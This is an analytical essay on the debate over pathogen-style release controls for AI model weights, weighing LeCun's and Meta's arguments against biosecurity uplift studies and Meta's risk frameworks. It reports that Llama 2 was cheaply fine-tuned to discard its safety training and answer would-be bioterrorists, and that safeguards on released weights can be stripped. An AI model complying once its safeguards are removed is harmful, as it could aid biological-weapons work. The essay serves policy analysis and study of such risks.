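# How Yann LeCun, Meta, Mozilla and Hugging Face argue against pathogen-style controls on AI model weights

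## What pathogen-style controls would mean for model weights

An AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, is mostly a very long list of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights by running the model on enormous numbers of examples and adjusting them until the output improves. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Others, including for years Meta, the owner of Facebook, have posted theirs for anyone to download. Some biosecurity and AI safety researchers want governments to treat the release of weights for the most powerful models much as they treat risky research on pathogens, with review before release, danger thresholds, and restricted access or licensing. They argue mainly that a capable model could help someone make a biological weapon and that nobody can take back published weights.

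The best-known opponents of such controls are Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was Meta's chief AI scientist for years; Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive; Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser; and Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing models. To understand their objections, it helps to know what the controls would involve and the argument for them.

### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

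Users reach a closed model only through its developer's service, so the developer can watch for misuse, tighten filters and cut off accounts. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Defenders of these models often call them "open source", a looser use of the term because the training data and code may stay private.

The NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, described in its 2024 report on open weights what changes when a developer publishes a model's weights. Users can adapt the model to purposes the developer never had in mind, often by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on new data at far less than the original cost. They can also run it on their own machines, which suits a hospital that may not send patient records to an outside company but also means that nobody monitors how the model is used. The developer cannot withdraw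 the weights either. The French company Mistral AI published its model Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that passes a file between users' own computers, so there is no central copy to delete.

The irreversibility claim is that nobody can recall published weights, so nobody can undo a mistaken release. The point about copies is hardly disputed. Hugging Face itself told the NTIA that weights can pass directly between individuals or by torrent. The agency qualified this by noting that very large models tend to run in commercial data centres, where takedown requests are more effective than they are against small models.

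The training and filters meant to make a model refuse dangerous requests don't give lasting protection either, because people who have the weights can remove these safeguards. Users also find ways around the safeguards on closed models, but the developers of those models can respond.

### How the United States oversees risky pathogen research

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties. Scientists do it to predict how viruses will evolve and to design vaccines, according to *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, a report from CIDRAP's infectious-disease news service at the University of Minnesota. The policy dispute concerns experiments that could make a pathogen more dangerous. Biologists call such work "dual-use" because the same result can help make a vaccine or a weapon.

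The governing document in late 2026 is the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which dates from 20 July. Its trigger has two parts. The research must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of at least one of seven outcomes:

- making a biological agent more harmful
- weakening immunity or vaccines against it
- making it resist treatment or escape detection
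- making it more stable or better at spreading
- changing which hosts it infects
- making hosts more susceptible to it
- re-creating an extinct or eradicated agent

It must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals. The 2024 policy that this one replaced relied much more on lists of named agents, according to a notice from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The new policy applies to experiments based on what they might produce.

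The scientist must first state in writing whether a proposal meets the definition. If it might, a committee of at least five people at the scientist's institution helps write a risk-benefit assessment and a plan for reducing the risk. A single independent board then advises the funding agency, normally within 90 days. The board may also audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a project does not meet the definition. Agencies may not fund dangerous gain-of-function research. They may fund borderline projects only after the board concludes that the work falls outside the definition, and then under conditions such as altered experiments, cybersecurity, limits on laboratory access, and notice to journals before the scientists submit a paper. If a project later comes to meet the definition, the scientist must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Breaches can lead to a loss of federal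 life-science funding for up to five years.

Many of these controls were not yet in effect in late 2026. NIH stopped accepting applications for dangerous gain-of-function work in May 2025 under an executive order, according to its *Implementation Update*. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept flagged projects on hold until the agency had written its own requirements, and gave agencies 120 days, to mid-November, to produce guidance. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes for researchers, still described those projects as paused. The American Society for Microbiology criticized the policy, telling CIDRAP that the money should go into safe facilities and training and that the policy's broad categories would hamper the response to future outbreaks.

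Two limits of the policy matter for anyone who wants to copy it. First, it works through federal funding. The government only encourages privately funded laboratories to follow it, and concedes that stopping their work would take new legislation. Separate rules on possessing and exporting dangerous agents remain in place. Second, the policy leaves software mostly alone. It prohibits purely computational research, including building models that design new biological agents, only when the research involves a foreign country, institution or person on a list of concern. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) pointed out that the administration chose to have an interagency group monitor AI's role in biology rather than ban its use. Pathogen-style controls on weights would therefore be new, rather than an application of the existing rules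 for pathogens.

### The same elements applied to weights

The closest thing to a detailed proposal is *Response to NTIA RFC on Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models*, submitted in March 2024 by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a university group that studies pandemics and biological weapons. The comment's proposals resemble the pathogen rules, although it does not draw the comparison with gain-of-function research.

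Biologists assess an experiment before starting it, whereas developers would test a model after finishing it but before publishing it. The center asked the government to develop tests for two pandemic-level risks. The first is that a model could make it substantially faster or easier to bring back dangerous viruses that are extinct or survive only in laboratories and repositories. The second is that it could do the same for creating new or enhanced agents that could start a pandemic. Both risks closely resemble outcomes among the seven in the federal policy.

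The same two risks could define the capability threshold above which a developer may not freely publish a model's weights. AI companies have drafted their own thresholds. Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, has one for models that could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If a model crosses that threshold, Anthropic strengthens the safeguards on a service it still controls. An open-weight developer would have a reason not to release the weights at all, because other people can remove its safeguards.

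For model weights, containment would mean limiting access to vetted users. The NTIA described arrangements in which approved researchers receive weights that the public does not, and staged releases that leave time for problems to appear. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security accepted that vaccine developers may need models with dangerous capabilities, but argued that this does not justify unlimited access. Vetted access is only partly like a locked laboratory, because a researcher who has the file can copy it. Access through a monitored service would be closer to containment, but researchers would lose some of the freedom to inspect and modify the weights that makes having them useful.

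Pathogen oversight relies mainly on the threat of losing federal grants, which has no force against a company that pays for its own training. A government could instead require a licence before release, or it could use export controls, the route the center examined. The United States has used export controls against biological weapons for more than 70 years, and they can cover technical information shared within the country as well as goods shipped abroad. The Commerce Department could conceivably use them to stop a developer from posting dangerous weights. In 2024 the center asked the government to prepare narrowly targeted controls, but not to impose any. It conceded that earlier attempts to control open software were a cautionary tale, and that officials would have to consider whether equivalent models were available from places the United States cannot control.

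Pathogen-style controls on model weights would be stricter in one respect than the controls they copy if they let an official block publication. The closest thing in biology to releasing weights is publishing a paper. Apart from the conditions attached to grants, federal policy on papers only suggests that journals consider closer review of worrying manuscripts.

### The argument for controls

Leaving the comparison aside, the case for controls runs roughly as follows.

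1. A capable open-weight model could materially help someone make or use a biological weapon. This is the bio-misuse claim.
2. The help would go beyond what search engines, closed models and other existing tools already allow.
3. Nobody can recall published weights, so nobody can undo a mistaken release. This is the irreversibility claim.
4. Above some level of capability, the expected harm from release is greater than the benefits of openness.
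5. Tests can pick out such models, well enough to act on, before anyone publishes them.
6. Review must therefore come before release, and the reviewer must be able to refuse.

The argument for pathogen-style controls does not require weights to resemble viruses. Someone who finds the analogy with gain-of-function research absurd still has to say which premise is false, and finding it apt does not prove any of the premises. The objections of LeCun, Zuckerberg, Mozilla and Hugging Face matter for how they affect the claims underlying the comparison, especially the bio-misuse and irreversibility claims.

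The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security granted that the language models of early 2024 did not substantially help with planning a biological attack, and that the first small studies had found no statistically significant advantage over internet search. But it argued that present capabilities are "a poor proxy" for those of the next few years. It noted that models were improving fast, and that nobody had published a test of models deliberately trained on the relevant data, or of language models used with specialised tools for biological design. Machines, some of which could be hired remotely, were also taking over laboratory work that had once required manual skill.

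Later developments have moved toward that forecast without settling the matter. In 2025 Anthropic said it could not rule out that its model Claude Opus 4 had reached the threshold quoted above, but did not say that it had. In June 2026, Nextgov reported, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed an open letter describing "a real possibility" of AI eroding the knowledge barriers around biological weapons. But the signatories asked for mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders, which controls materials and would work whether or not the weights were public.

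Premise 2 concerns marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what existing tools already allow. The NTIA broke this into comparisons with closed models, with other technology such as search engines and smaller models, and with weights that are already public. Under the last comparison, each release raises the baseline, so the next model of similar ability adds little risk, and a series of releases could add up to a total risk that no reviewer would have approved all at once. The agency partly recognized this problem, warning that the existence of unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another. Still, Meta, Mozilla and the Johns Hopkins center all endorsed marginal risk as a test in their comments to the agency.

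The center's best illustration of irreversibility is Evo, an openly published model that designs DNA, RNA and proteins. As a precaution, its developers left out of the training data all viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes plants, animals and people. Less than a month after publication, outsiders had fine-tuned Evo on data about the protein shells of adeno-associated viruses, which infect humans. The center concluded that a developer's decision to withhold a dangerous capability "is far from final" once the weights are public. Adeno-associated viruses are not known to cause disease, and gene therapists use them as carriers, so nobody made anything dangerous. But the episode shows that outsiders can quickly start to fill a gap in the training data. A reviewer would therefore have to test the model as published and also consider what a modest amount of further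 training could add.

Even people who accept the bio-misuse claim disagree about Premise 4. *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?*, an essay written soon after the release of Claude Opus 4, estimates that open-weight models able to give amateurs significant help with biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation. The estimate assumes that COVID-19 killed around 30 million people and that such models would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%". An increase of exactly 0.1 percentage points would give 30,000 expected deaths a year, so the 100,000 figure requires an increase about three times as large, or deadlier pandemics. The author calls the estimate quite uncertain.

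The essay nonetheless advises people who worry most about AI escaping human control not to campaign against release at that first threshold. Public weights let outside researchers study how to make AI safe and show the public what AI can do. The author thinks these benefits probably outweigh the deaths. One commenter replied that safety researchers had barely used the largest open models and worked mostly with small ones, which would remove much of the benefit. The author expects release to become harmful at higher levels of capability, for instance once models can greatly speed up AI research. The disagreement is therefore partly about where to set the threshold. The Johns Hopkins comment is compatible with that, since it insists that openness has real benefits and that limits should be narrow.

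Premise 5 gets the least attention and may be the hardest to satisfy. Most research has been on models that are already out, and the NTIA observed that such work cannot measure what a future release would add. Evidence strong enough to justify holding a model back might therefore arrive only after its release. Supporters of controls take this as a reason to build better tests now, while to a sceptic it means the reviewer would be refusing releases on a guess.

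## Yann LeCun: instructions are not a weapon

LeCun has answered the bio-misuse claim directly, though not in his most formal statement on open models, *Testimony of Yann LeCun* (2023), which he gave to the US Senate's intelligence committee that September as Meta's chief AI scientist. There he argued that openness makes AI safer because more people can test a system, find its faults and fix them. He also stressed that language models "have limited abilities to reason" and that even the most powerful systems were far from human intelligence. His example was that a child can quickly learn to clear the table and fill the dishwasher, while no domestic robot could.

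LeCun named two misuses, phishing and misinformation, and did not mention biological weapons or the recall of published weights. He said that his case for openness "doesn't mean that every model can or should be open sourced", but he did not say how to decide which models to hold back. He also welcomed work with regulators on standards for red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Taken literally, these statements leave room for some review before release, but LeCun has since become much less accommodating.

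### What LeCun says about biological weapons

In March 2024 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked LeCun whether a language model makes it any easier to build a bioweapon than a Google search does. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun replied that a growing number of studies suggested a model doesn't help someone who already has a search engine and a library. He then argued that a list of instructions is a long way from a working weapon. If you give 50 experienced engineers precise instructions for a rocket engine, he said, "you're still going to have to blow up a dozen of them" before one works. In his view, biological weapons require the same kind of practical expertise, which a language model can't supply.

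He added that nobody, not even a country, has used biological weapons, because countries can't protect their own people against them. The historical claim is wrong. Japan used them in China during the Second World War, and the anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States. Fear of harming their own people probably does restrain governments, but it would do less to restrain a small group that wants mass death.

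LeCun still held this view when he spoke at the United Nations in mid-2026. He said that dangers such as someone "getting a recipe for a bio-weapon" were "very widely overstated", according to the transcript Belshaw (2026) published as *On the importance of Open Source AI*. He offered no new evidence for this. The studies he had appealed to in 2024 were early ones, and there are now many more.

### The missing comparison group

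One early experiment used Meta's open-weight model. Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, asked 17 people to find out how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. The participants ranged from beginners to graduate students in synthetic biology. The researchers chose this virus because most people now have some immunity to its descendants, so it is unlikely to cause a new pandemic.

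Participants posed openly as bioterrorists and questioned two versions of Llama 2 for one to three hours, searching the web as needed. The ordinary version almost always refused. The other version, which outsiders had fine-tuned to ignore its safety training, nearly always complied. The fine-tuning cost about $200, whereas renting the computing power to train the original would have cost an estimated $3 million to $6 million. Nobody ended up with a complete plan, although one person came very close. The researchers then checked the gaps and found that the altered model could fill each one if asked the right question. Users also had to recognise its frequent errors.

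The experiment is good evidence that safeguards do not survive publication, but much weaker evidence that the model helped. The pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn (2023), in *Propaganda or Science*, objected that no group had attempted the task using only the internet. The researchers had compiled their checklist of necessary information from public sources, so an expert could evidently find it without a model, but nobody had measured how much of it a beginner could find. 1a3orn argues that evidence against open models has to show both that they provide information people can't easily get elsewhere and that lacking it is a serious obstacle to making a weapon, and LeCun denies both claims.

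One of the paper's authors conceded in the comments that a search-only group would have made the study substantially more rigorous, and said the team had considered one and decided against it. The paper therefore did not show that the open models of 2023 significantly increased the risk from non-experts. The author still defended the claim about future models, arguing that a model is more useful as a cheap expert tutor than as a store of facts. A newcomer to a laboratory mostly needs answers to the questions people take to a senior graduate student, such as how to check that a step has worked. The author also asked whether the sceptics would bet on language models having roughly no effect on pharmaceutical research over the next three to ten years.

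1a3orn replied that questions of this kind sound innocent, so a closed model would answer them too. This weakens the case for treating open weights differently, but it doesn't show that the tutoring is useless.

Both sides can cite Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s. The cult had money, motivation and a trained virologist, and it still failed, which fits LeCun's view that the practical work is the hard part. But *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Misuse*, a paper that 1a3orn examines, relays the hypothesis that the virologist had misunderstood something basic about the agent. If the hypothesis is right, part of what the cult lacked was basic knowledge that a chatbot would now readily explain.

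### Studies of planning and knowledge

Two studies from January 2024 did include people who had only the internet. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest of RAND, an American research institute, had 36 people with varying expertise plan an attack. Some used one of two language models as well as the internet. Plans made with one model scored slightly lower than plans made with the internet alone, and plans made with the other scored slightly higher. Neither difference was statistically significant, meaning that chance could easily explain it. The participants used public versions of the models, which repeatedly refused requests, so the study provides little evidence about open weights with the safeguards removed.

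OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and gave the experts a version of GPT-4 that refused less. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Completeness rose by 0.82 and 0.41 points. None of these gains was statistically significant.

LeCun's summary in March 2024 was therefore a reasonable reading of the research at the time, though a little too confident. Studies this small can miss a modest effect, and OpenAI's results all showed some increase.

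The later studies give LeCun's argument less support. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested beginners on eight sets of biology problems. Beginners with a model were 4.16 times as accurate as those without one (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets for which the researchers had expert scores. But they did worse than the models did alone, which suggests that they often failed to use or trust a good answer.

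Models also help trained biologists. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 4.5* (2025) reports that experts with the model did 1.97 times as well on a virus reconstruction task as experts with only the internet. Its *System Card: Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes a trial in which 33 biologists with doctorates wrote plans for catastrophic scenarios. Those with a model averaged 0.64 out of 1 and those without averaged 0.37, a significant difference. No plan was fully viable.

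Anthropic sells closed models, so a sceptic may want to discount its figures. There are contrary results too. In *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure* (2025), Esvelt asked biologists to predict the effects of mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. Those who used a model did slightly but not significantly worse, partly because its errors misled them. But the claim that a model adds nothing to a search engine and a library no longer fits most of the evidence about knowledge and planning.

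### Studies in real laboratories

LeCun's stronger argument is about laboratory work, and only laboratory trials can test it. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025) had ten beginners try to make bacteria produce proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin. The researchers noticed some benefit from having a model, but with ten people the result was not significant.

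In the largest trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 beginners to work with or without language models on harmless tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Hardly anyone in either group completed the whole series of tasks. Across the tasks, the researchers estimated that a model made success 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from a drop of about a quarter to more than a doubling. The clearest sign that models helped was in growing cells, and people with models tended to get further through the steps. In both trials, wrong answers wasted participants' time, and many participants lacked the basic skills to act on the right ones.

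This is the best evidence LeCun has. People who could get expert-level written answers still mostly failed at the lab work, much as the rocket engine comparison would predict. The bio-misuse claim looks considerably weaker than the knowledge tests alone would suggest, at least for beginners using mid-2025 models.

A model may still help, though LeCun said it "will not help you with that". The larger trial's estimate leans towards some benefit, and models have improved a great deal since. A good tutor should also be most useful during trial and error, because explaining why one engine exploded may prevent further failures. The evidence on whether models can do this is mixed. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex scored 43.8% on ProtocolQA, a test of troubleshooting laboratory procedures, against 54% for experts, but the UK's AI Security Institute found that some models had passed PhD level at troubleshooting.

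The trials also leave out the people who face the lowest practical barrier. Gopal and colleagues cite an estimate that as many as 30,000 researchers have the laboratory skills to assemble an influenza virus. They correspond to LeCun's experienced engineers, except that they have already built working engines. Presumably very few of them want to cause a pandemic, but a trial with beginners can't be used to judge how much a model would help one who did. As of mid-2026, nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial with trained biologists.

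### Whether models still reason poorly

LeCun's 2023 premise that language models have limited powers of reasoning has not held up in its original form, and he now qualifies it. At the United Nations he said that these systems are smart in two areas, coding and mathematics, where they "can invent new things a little bit" because a computer can check the result. AI has since solved hard open problems in mathematics, so "a little bit" was an understatement. He told an audience in Seoul in October 2026 that outside mathematics and software, AI still only replays what people already know (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*).

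Research in biology is already testing that narrower claim. In November 2026 OpenAI published *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, reporting that its general-purpose models could design new proteins. In laboratory tests, 35 of 322 designs attached to their targets, though the general-purpose models had some help from specialised ones. The success rate is modest and the work has nothing to do with making a pathogen, but designing new proteins is hard to describe as replaying known facts.

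Even if LeCun were right about this, it would give his argument less support than it needs. Someone trying to re-create a known virus needs clear explanations of existing methods, not new discoveries. Original reasoning matters more for creating new or enhanced agents, the other danger that the Johns Hopkins center singled out.

His favourite comparison has a similar weakness. At the VivaTech fair in Paris in June 2026, the French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reported, LeCun likened language models to the printing press because they spread knowledge rather than generate it. He called anyone who would block them on grounds of danger "a medieval obscurantist". But the bio-misuse concern is largely about the spread of knowledge. The comparison gives a reason to expect great benefits from spreading knowledge, but it can't show that all knowledge is safe to spread.

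### Who gains from the warnings

LeCun left Meta around the end of 2025 and now chairs AMI Labs, a company working on AI that can deal with the physical world. Since then he has said more about the people giving the warnings than about biology. He was already suspicious of them at Meta. The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown* reports that he argued then that regulating AI research and development could be counterproductive and lead to "regulatory capture", in which an industry's leaders shape the rules to suit themselves. That objection doesn't settle whether to control weights, because they are both a product of research and something the public can use the day they are released.

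By 2026 LeCun was making the charge more bluntly, saying at VivaTech that companies like Anthropic were "basically lobbying to essentially make open source illegal". On 22 November he wrote on X that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had been "hyping the dangers" since GPT-2 so that open models would become illegal and "he would stay in control", as Faisal (2026) reported in *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud*.

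GPT-2 is a fair example for LeCun to choose. In February 2019 OpenAI, where Amodei was then a research executive, withheld the full version of this language model for fear that it would flood the internet with fake news. Cornell researchers later measured how credible people found its output, as the Chinese news site 观察者网 recounts in *图灵奖得主锐评Anthropic掌门人：中世纪邪教* (2026). On a ten-point scale, the full model scored 6.91 and a version half its size, already public, scored 6.72. OpenAI's warning looks overstated, but it concerned a far weaker model and a different danger. The example is therefore a reason to ask for evidence about biology, but it can't replace that evidence.

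The charge overstates what Anthropic asks for. Amodei wrote in July 2026 that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". Its requests include mandatory safety testing for sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and tighter export controls on chips, according to *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the company has never called for banning open-weight* (Constantin, 2026). LeCun has some reason to be suspicious, because a test that a model can fail could keep some weights private, and Anthropic would gain from having fewer free competitors. But that gain doesn't make its warning false. The trials in real laboratories are a much better argument against the bio-misuse claim than Amodei's motives are.

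LeCun's accusation reflects a worry about concentrated control of AI, which he plainly takes more seriously than bioweapons. He told the United Nations that if people get most of their information through AI assistants, leaving those assistants to a handful of American and Chinese companies endangers democracy and cultural diversity. This is an argument about the balance of harms, so it could hold even if open models carried some biological risk. He hasn't said how much risk would be too much.

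He has also argued that good AI will defeat bad AI. On the podcast he imagined "my smart AI police against your rogue AI". When Perrigo, in *Scrutinizing Meta's Top AI Scientist*, objected that the police have a monopoly on force and that a world of open models would have no such monopoly, LeCun pointed to how easily Americans can buy guns. In both conversations the threat was a badly behaved AI system, and he didn't extend the argument to pathogens. The argument would need extending to cover the delay in responding to an outbreak. Gopal and colleagues note that variants of the COVID-19 virus crossed the world in weeks, while developing and distributing countermeasures took more than a year.

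### Weights that nobody can take back

LeCun's November post, a reply to a video of Amodei's Senate testimony from July 2023, is the closest he seems to have come to addressing the irreversibility claim. Amodei had contrasted the control that a developer keeps over a closed model with an uncontrolled release, after which "it's entirely out of your hands". LeCun compared this position to the Ottoman Empire banning the printing press to keep control of dogma. His reply was about who holds power and didn't address Amodei's point that a released model can't be recalled. Many supporters of open weights would reply the same way, since they count it as a strength that no single company can decide who uses a model, as Axios noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). That is a reason to accept irreversibility, but it doesn't settle what anyone should do after releasing the wrong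 model.

When LeCun discusses safety, he tends to assume that somebody can still make corrections. In Seoul he said that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers. That is true, but someone undid this fine-tuning in Llama 2 for $200. On the podcast he hoped that future systems, including open ones, would have guardrails built into the objective they pursue, but whoever holds the weights and code could presumably rewrite that objective. He also compared AI safety to the development of the turbojet, which engineers made reliable by gradual refinement. But nobody can withdraw published weights for repair the way a regulator can ground every aircraft with a faulty engine.

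## Mark Zuckerberg and Meta: defenders will have more computing power

Zuckerberg accepts that people will try to use AI models for harm, but argues that society can cope as long as good models are widely available, because the institutions that protect people will have far more computing power than attackers. This case for open weights doesn't depend on AI being weak or laboratory work being hard. He set out this balance-of-power argument in July 2024, in a letter called "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward", and applied it to biological weapons two years later.

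### The 2024 letter

Zuckerberg published the letter alongside Llama 3.1, then one of the strongest models anyone could download. He divides the harms from AI into unintentional and intentional. Unintentional harm is damage that the people running a system didn't want, such as bad health advice or an AI pursuing some goal at humanity's expense. He thinks open models are safer in this respect because more people can inspect them. Pathogen-style controls are mainly meant to prevent intentional harm, where someone uses a model to hurt people.

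On intentional harm, Zuckerberg asks whether a model could facilitate more harm than information people can quickly find with Google, since models learn from what is already on the internet. Meta had tested this. In its technical paper on Llama 3, pairs of people spent six hours planning a fictitious biological or chemical attack, and access to the model brought no significant improvement over the internet alone. But Zuckerberg concedes that individuals may one day use AI to create "entirely new harms" out of public information.

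At that point he relies on the balance of power, arguing that if everyone has models of a similar generation, governments and large institutions can use their greater computing power to check small attackers. He gives the example of Meta's social networks, where the company's AI systems catch people who use smaller systems. This is an unusually easy case for the defender because Meta owns the networks, can see what happens on them and can delete an account in seconds. No health agency has that kind of control over an outbreak.

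Zuckerberg makes a separate argument about hostile states. He says their spies could easily steal models that "fit on a thumb drive", so keeping weights private would mostly deprive startups and universities of them while China got them anyway. Weights have leaked before. Meta gave the first Llama only to approved researchers in February 2023, and someone posted it publicly about a week later. But a government that steals a model has good reasons to keep it to itself, so Chinese espionage wouldn't normally put the weights in the hands of a small terrorist group, whereas publishing them would.

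Zuckerberg does not mention biological weapons or say that released weights cannot be recalled. His point about the thumb drive comes close to the second claim, but he uses it only against closed models.

Zuckerberg was frank about Meta's commercial interest. Apple's rules had limited what Meta could build on the iPhone, and he didn't want to depend on a competitor's AI in the same way. He also expected outside developers to improve Llama and the tools around it. Because "selling access to AI models isn't our business model", publishing weights cost Meta less than it would cost OpenAI or Anthropic. Meta's openness therefore depended on business conditions that could change.

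### Meta's own release thresholds

Just over six months later, Meta adopted rules that resemble pathogen-style controls, except that Meta applies them to itself. In its Frontier AI Framework, Meta (2025) listed three chemical and biological outcomes that it wanted to prevent:

- the spread of known medium-impact weapons to people with low or moderate skill
- the spread of high-impact biological weapons to highly skilled people
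- the development of high-impact biological weapons with new capabilities

Meta would test each advanced model against scenarios leading to these outcomes and assign it a risk level. A model was "high" risk if it gave significant uplift towards a scenario, and "critical" if the scenario couldn't happen without the model. Meta admitted that the science of testing was too weak to support numerical cut-offs for uplift, so senior staff would make the final judgement.

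In April 2026 the company replaced these rules with Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which changed what happens at each level.

| Risk level | 2025 rule | 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Stop development | Develop with mitigations |
| High | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations |
| Moderate (2026: moderate or lower) | Release | Deploy |

The change is smaller than it looks, because the 2025 rules also told staff to try to bring a high-risk model down to moderate. Meta made the rules stricter in another way, by now counting a model as high risk if it could "substantially contribute" to a scenario. But under the new default, much depends on whether the safeguards last.

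Meta does account for the risk that attackers will retrain open models. It says that before publishing a model, it will consider such attackers and will itself train the model on the dangerous subject to estimate how capable it could become. The Evo episode showed the need for this kind of testing. Other commitments make sense only for a closed model. Meta says that once a model crosses a threshold, mitigations must stay in place throughout the model's life, but it can't enforce this on other people's computers. In 2025, Meta listed better monitoring of released open models as a subject for future research.

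The pass mark for safeguards is also fairly low. In Meta's illustrative example, a model must refuse or safely answer at least 80% of questions relevant to biological weapons, and at least 40% when testers use typical methods to get around its safeguards. Meta says it may require higher percentages when the risk is greater.

Meta's 2026 framework covers outcomes that nobody could bring about with existing tools "without access to general-purpose AI". Because this baseline excludes AI, each release doesn't make the next one look harmless. But Meta still defines an uplift study as a comparison with people who have the internet and existing AI models, so the problem can return when it tests an individual model.

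### From closed models back to open weights

Zuckerberg had already become more cautious. In a July 2025 memo on "personal superintelligence", he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*). He attributed this to new safety concerns but didn't say whether biology was among them. In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model. Zuckerberg promised that open models would follow (Ars Technica, 2026, *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark*).

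Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* rated the model high risk for chemical and biological misuse before safeguards, because the company couldn't rule out that it would contribute materially to the scenarios in its framework. Meta then lowered the rating to "moderate or lower" by using refusals, systems for detecting persistent misuse, and long-term monitoring of users. Muse Spark scored 98% on the refusal test mentioned above with these protections, but Meta tested its deployed service, not the weights alone.

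Meta returned to open weights on 10 August with Muse Glimmer, a much smaller model that runs on a good home computer. According to Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, a copy of Meta's description of the model, Glimmer scored 37% on VCT, a test of practical virology knowledge, compared with 48% for Kimi K3, a larger open-weight model from China. Meta concluded that Glimmer was unlikely to enable new threats and rated its risk moderate or lower. This seems reasonable, since Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* gave the model 6 on a general index of ability, half the median for open models of its size.

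On 15 October, Meta released the promised weights of Muse Spark 1.2 under the name Muse Spark Open (PyTorch, *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights*, 2026). It had launched a stronger model, Muse Spark 1.3, about six weeks earlier (Wheatley, *Meta says it has caught up with Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). The open model has 816 billion weights and runs on two high-end Apple desktop computers.

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) acknowledged that open weights "carry their own considerations". Meta said it had therefore given the model extra safety training, and that the model met the company's thresholds for release. The announcement contains no biological scores. Meta put the detailed results in a separate model card and said a full evaluation report would be available soon.

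To justify this release convincingly, Meta would have to explain what changed after April. The original Muse Spark was high risk without safeguards, and version 1.2 is presumably at least as capable. If it would also count as high risk, Meta's framework requires safeguards that hold up against people who can retrain the model. The Llama 2 experiment suggests this standard is hard to meet. Meta also encouraged developers to customise the model and pointed them to software for it.

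Meta has a good argument about marginal risk. Kimi K3 was already available, and it beat the original Muse Spark on three of the six chemistry and biology tests where Meta published scores for both. In Meta's own test of the obstacles that hold back real biological attackers, an unnamed open model scored 56.3 against Muse Spark's 50. Keeping Muse Spark's weights private might therefore have denied attackers very little. But the next developer can cite Muse Spark Open in the same way to justify releasing its own weights.

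### What Zuckerberg now says about biology

Zuckerberg finally addressed biological weapons in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, published the day Glimmer came out. He writes that police and armies already have more weapons and intelligence than criminals do. With AI, he says, defenders will also be able to generate "significantly more intelligence from the same models", and will sometimes have better models. The claim about better models is new. The 2024 argument relied on everyone having similar models, but defenders can only have a better one if somebody delays its release to everyone else. Meta's delay in publishing Muse Spark 1.2 would fit such a policy, although Zuckerberg doesn't present it that way.

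On bio-misuse, Zuckerberg says people have been able to make "harmful compounds" for decades and this has rarely become a serious problem, perhaps because there is less money in it than in cyberattacks. He calls for humility, given how few precedents there are. He wants AI companies to keep reducing the risk in their models, but sees larger roles for governments. He wants them to control the production and distribution of dangerous materials, which he expects to be easier than controlling knowledge, and to speed up the development and approval of new treatments. If harmful examples begin to appear, he says, "we should adjust our strategy".

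The history is less reassuring than he suggests. Attacks may have been rare because few people wanted to carry them out, or because few of those who did were capable of it. Aum Shinrikyo, which wasn't seeking profit, is an example of the second. Once models made attacks easier, only a lack of willing attackers would still protect anyone.

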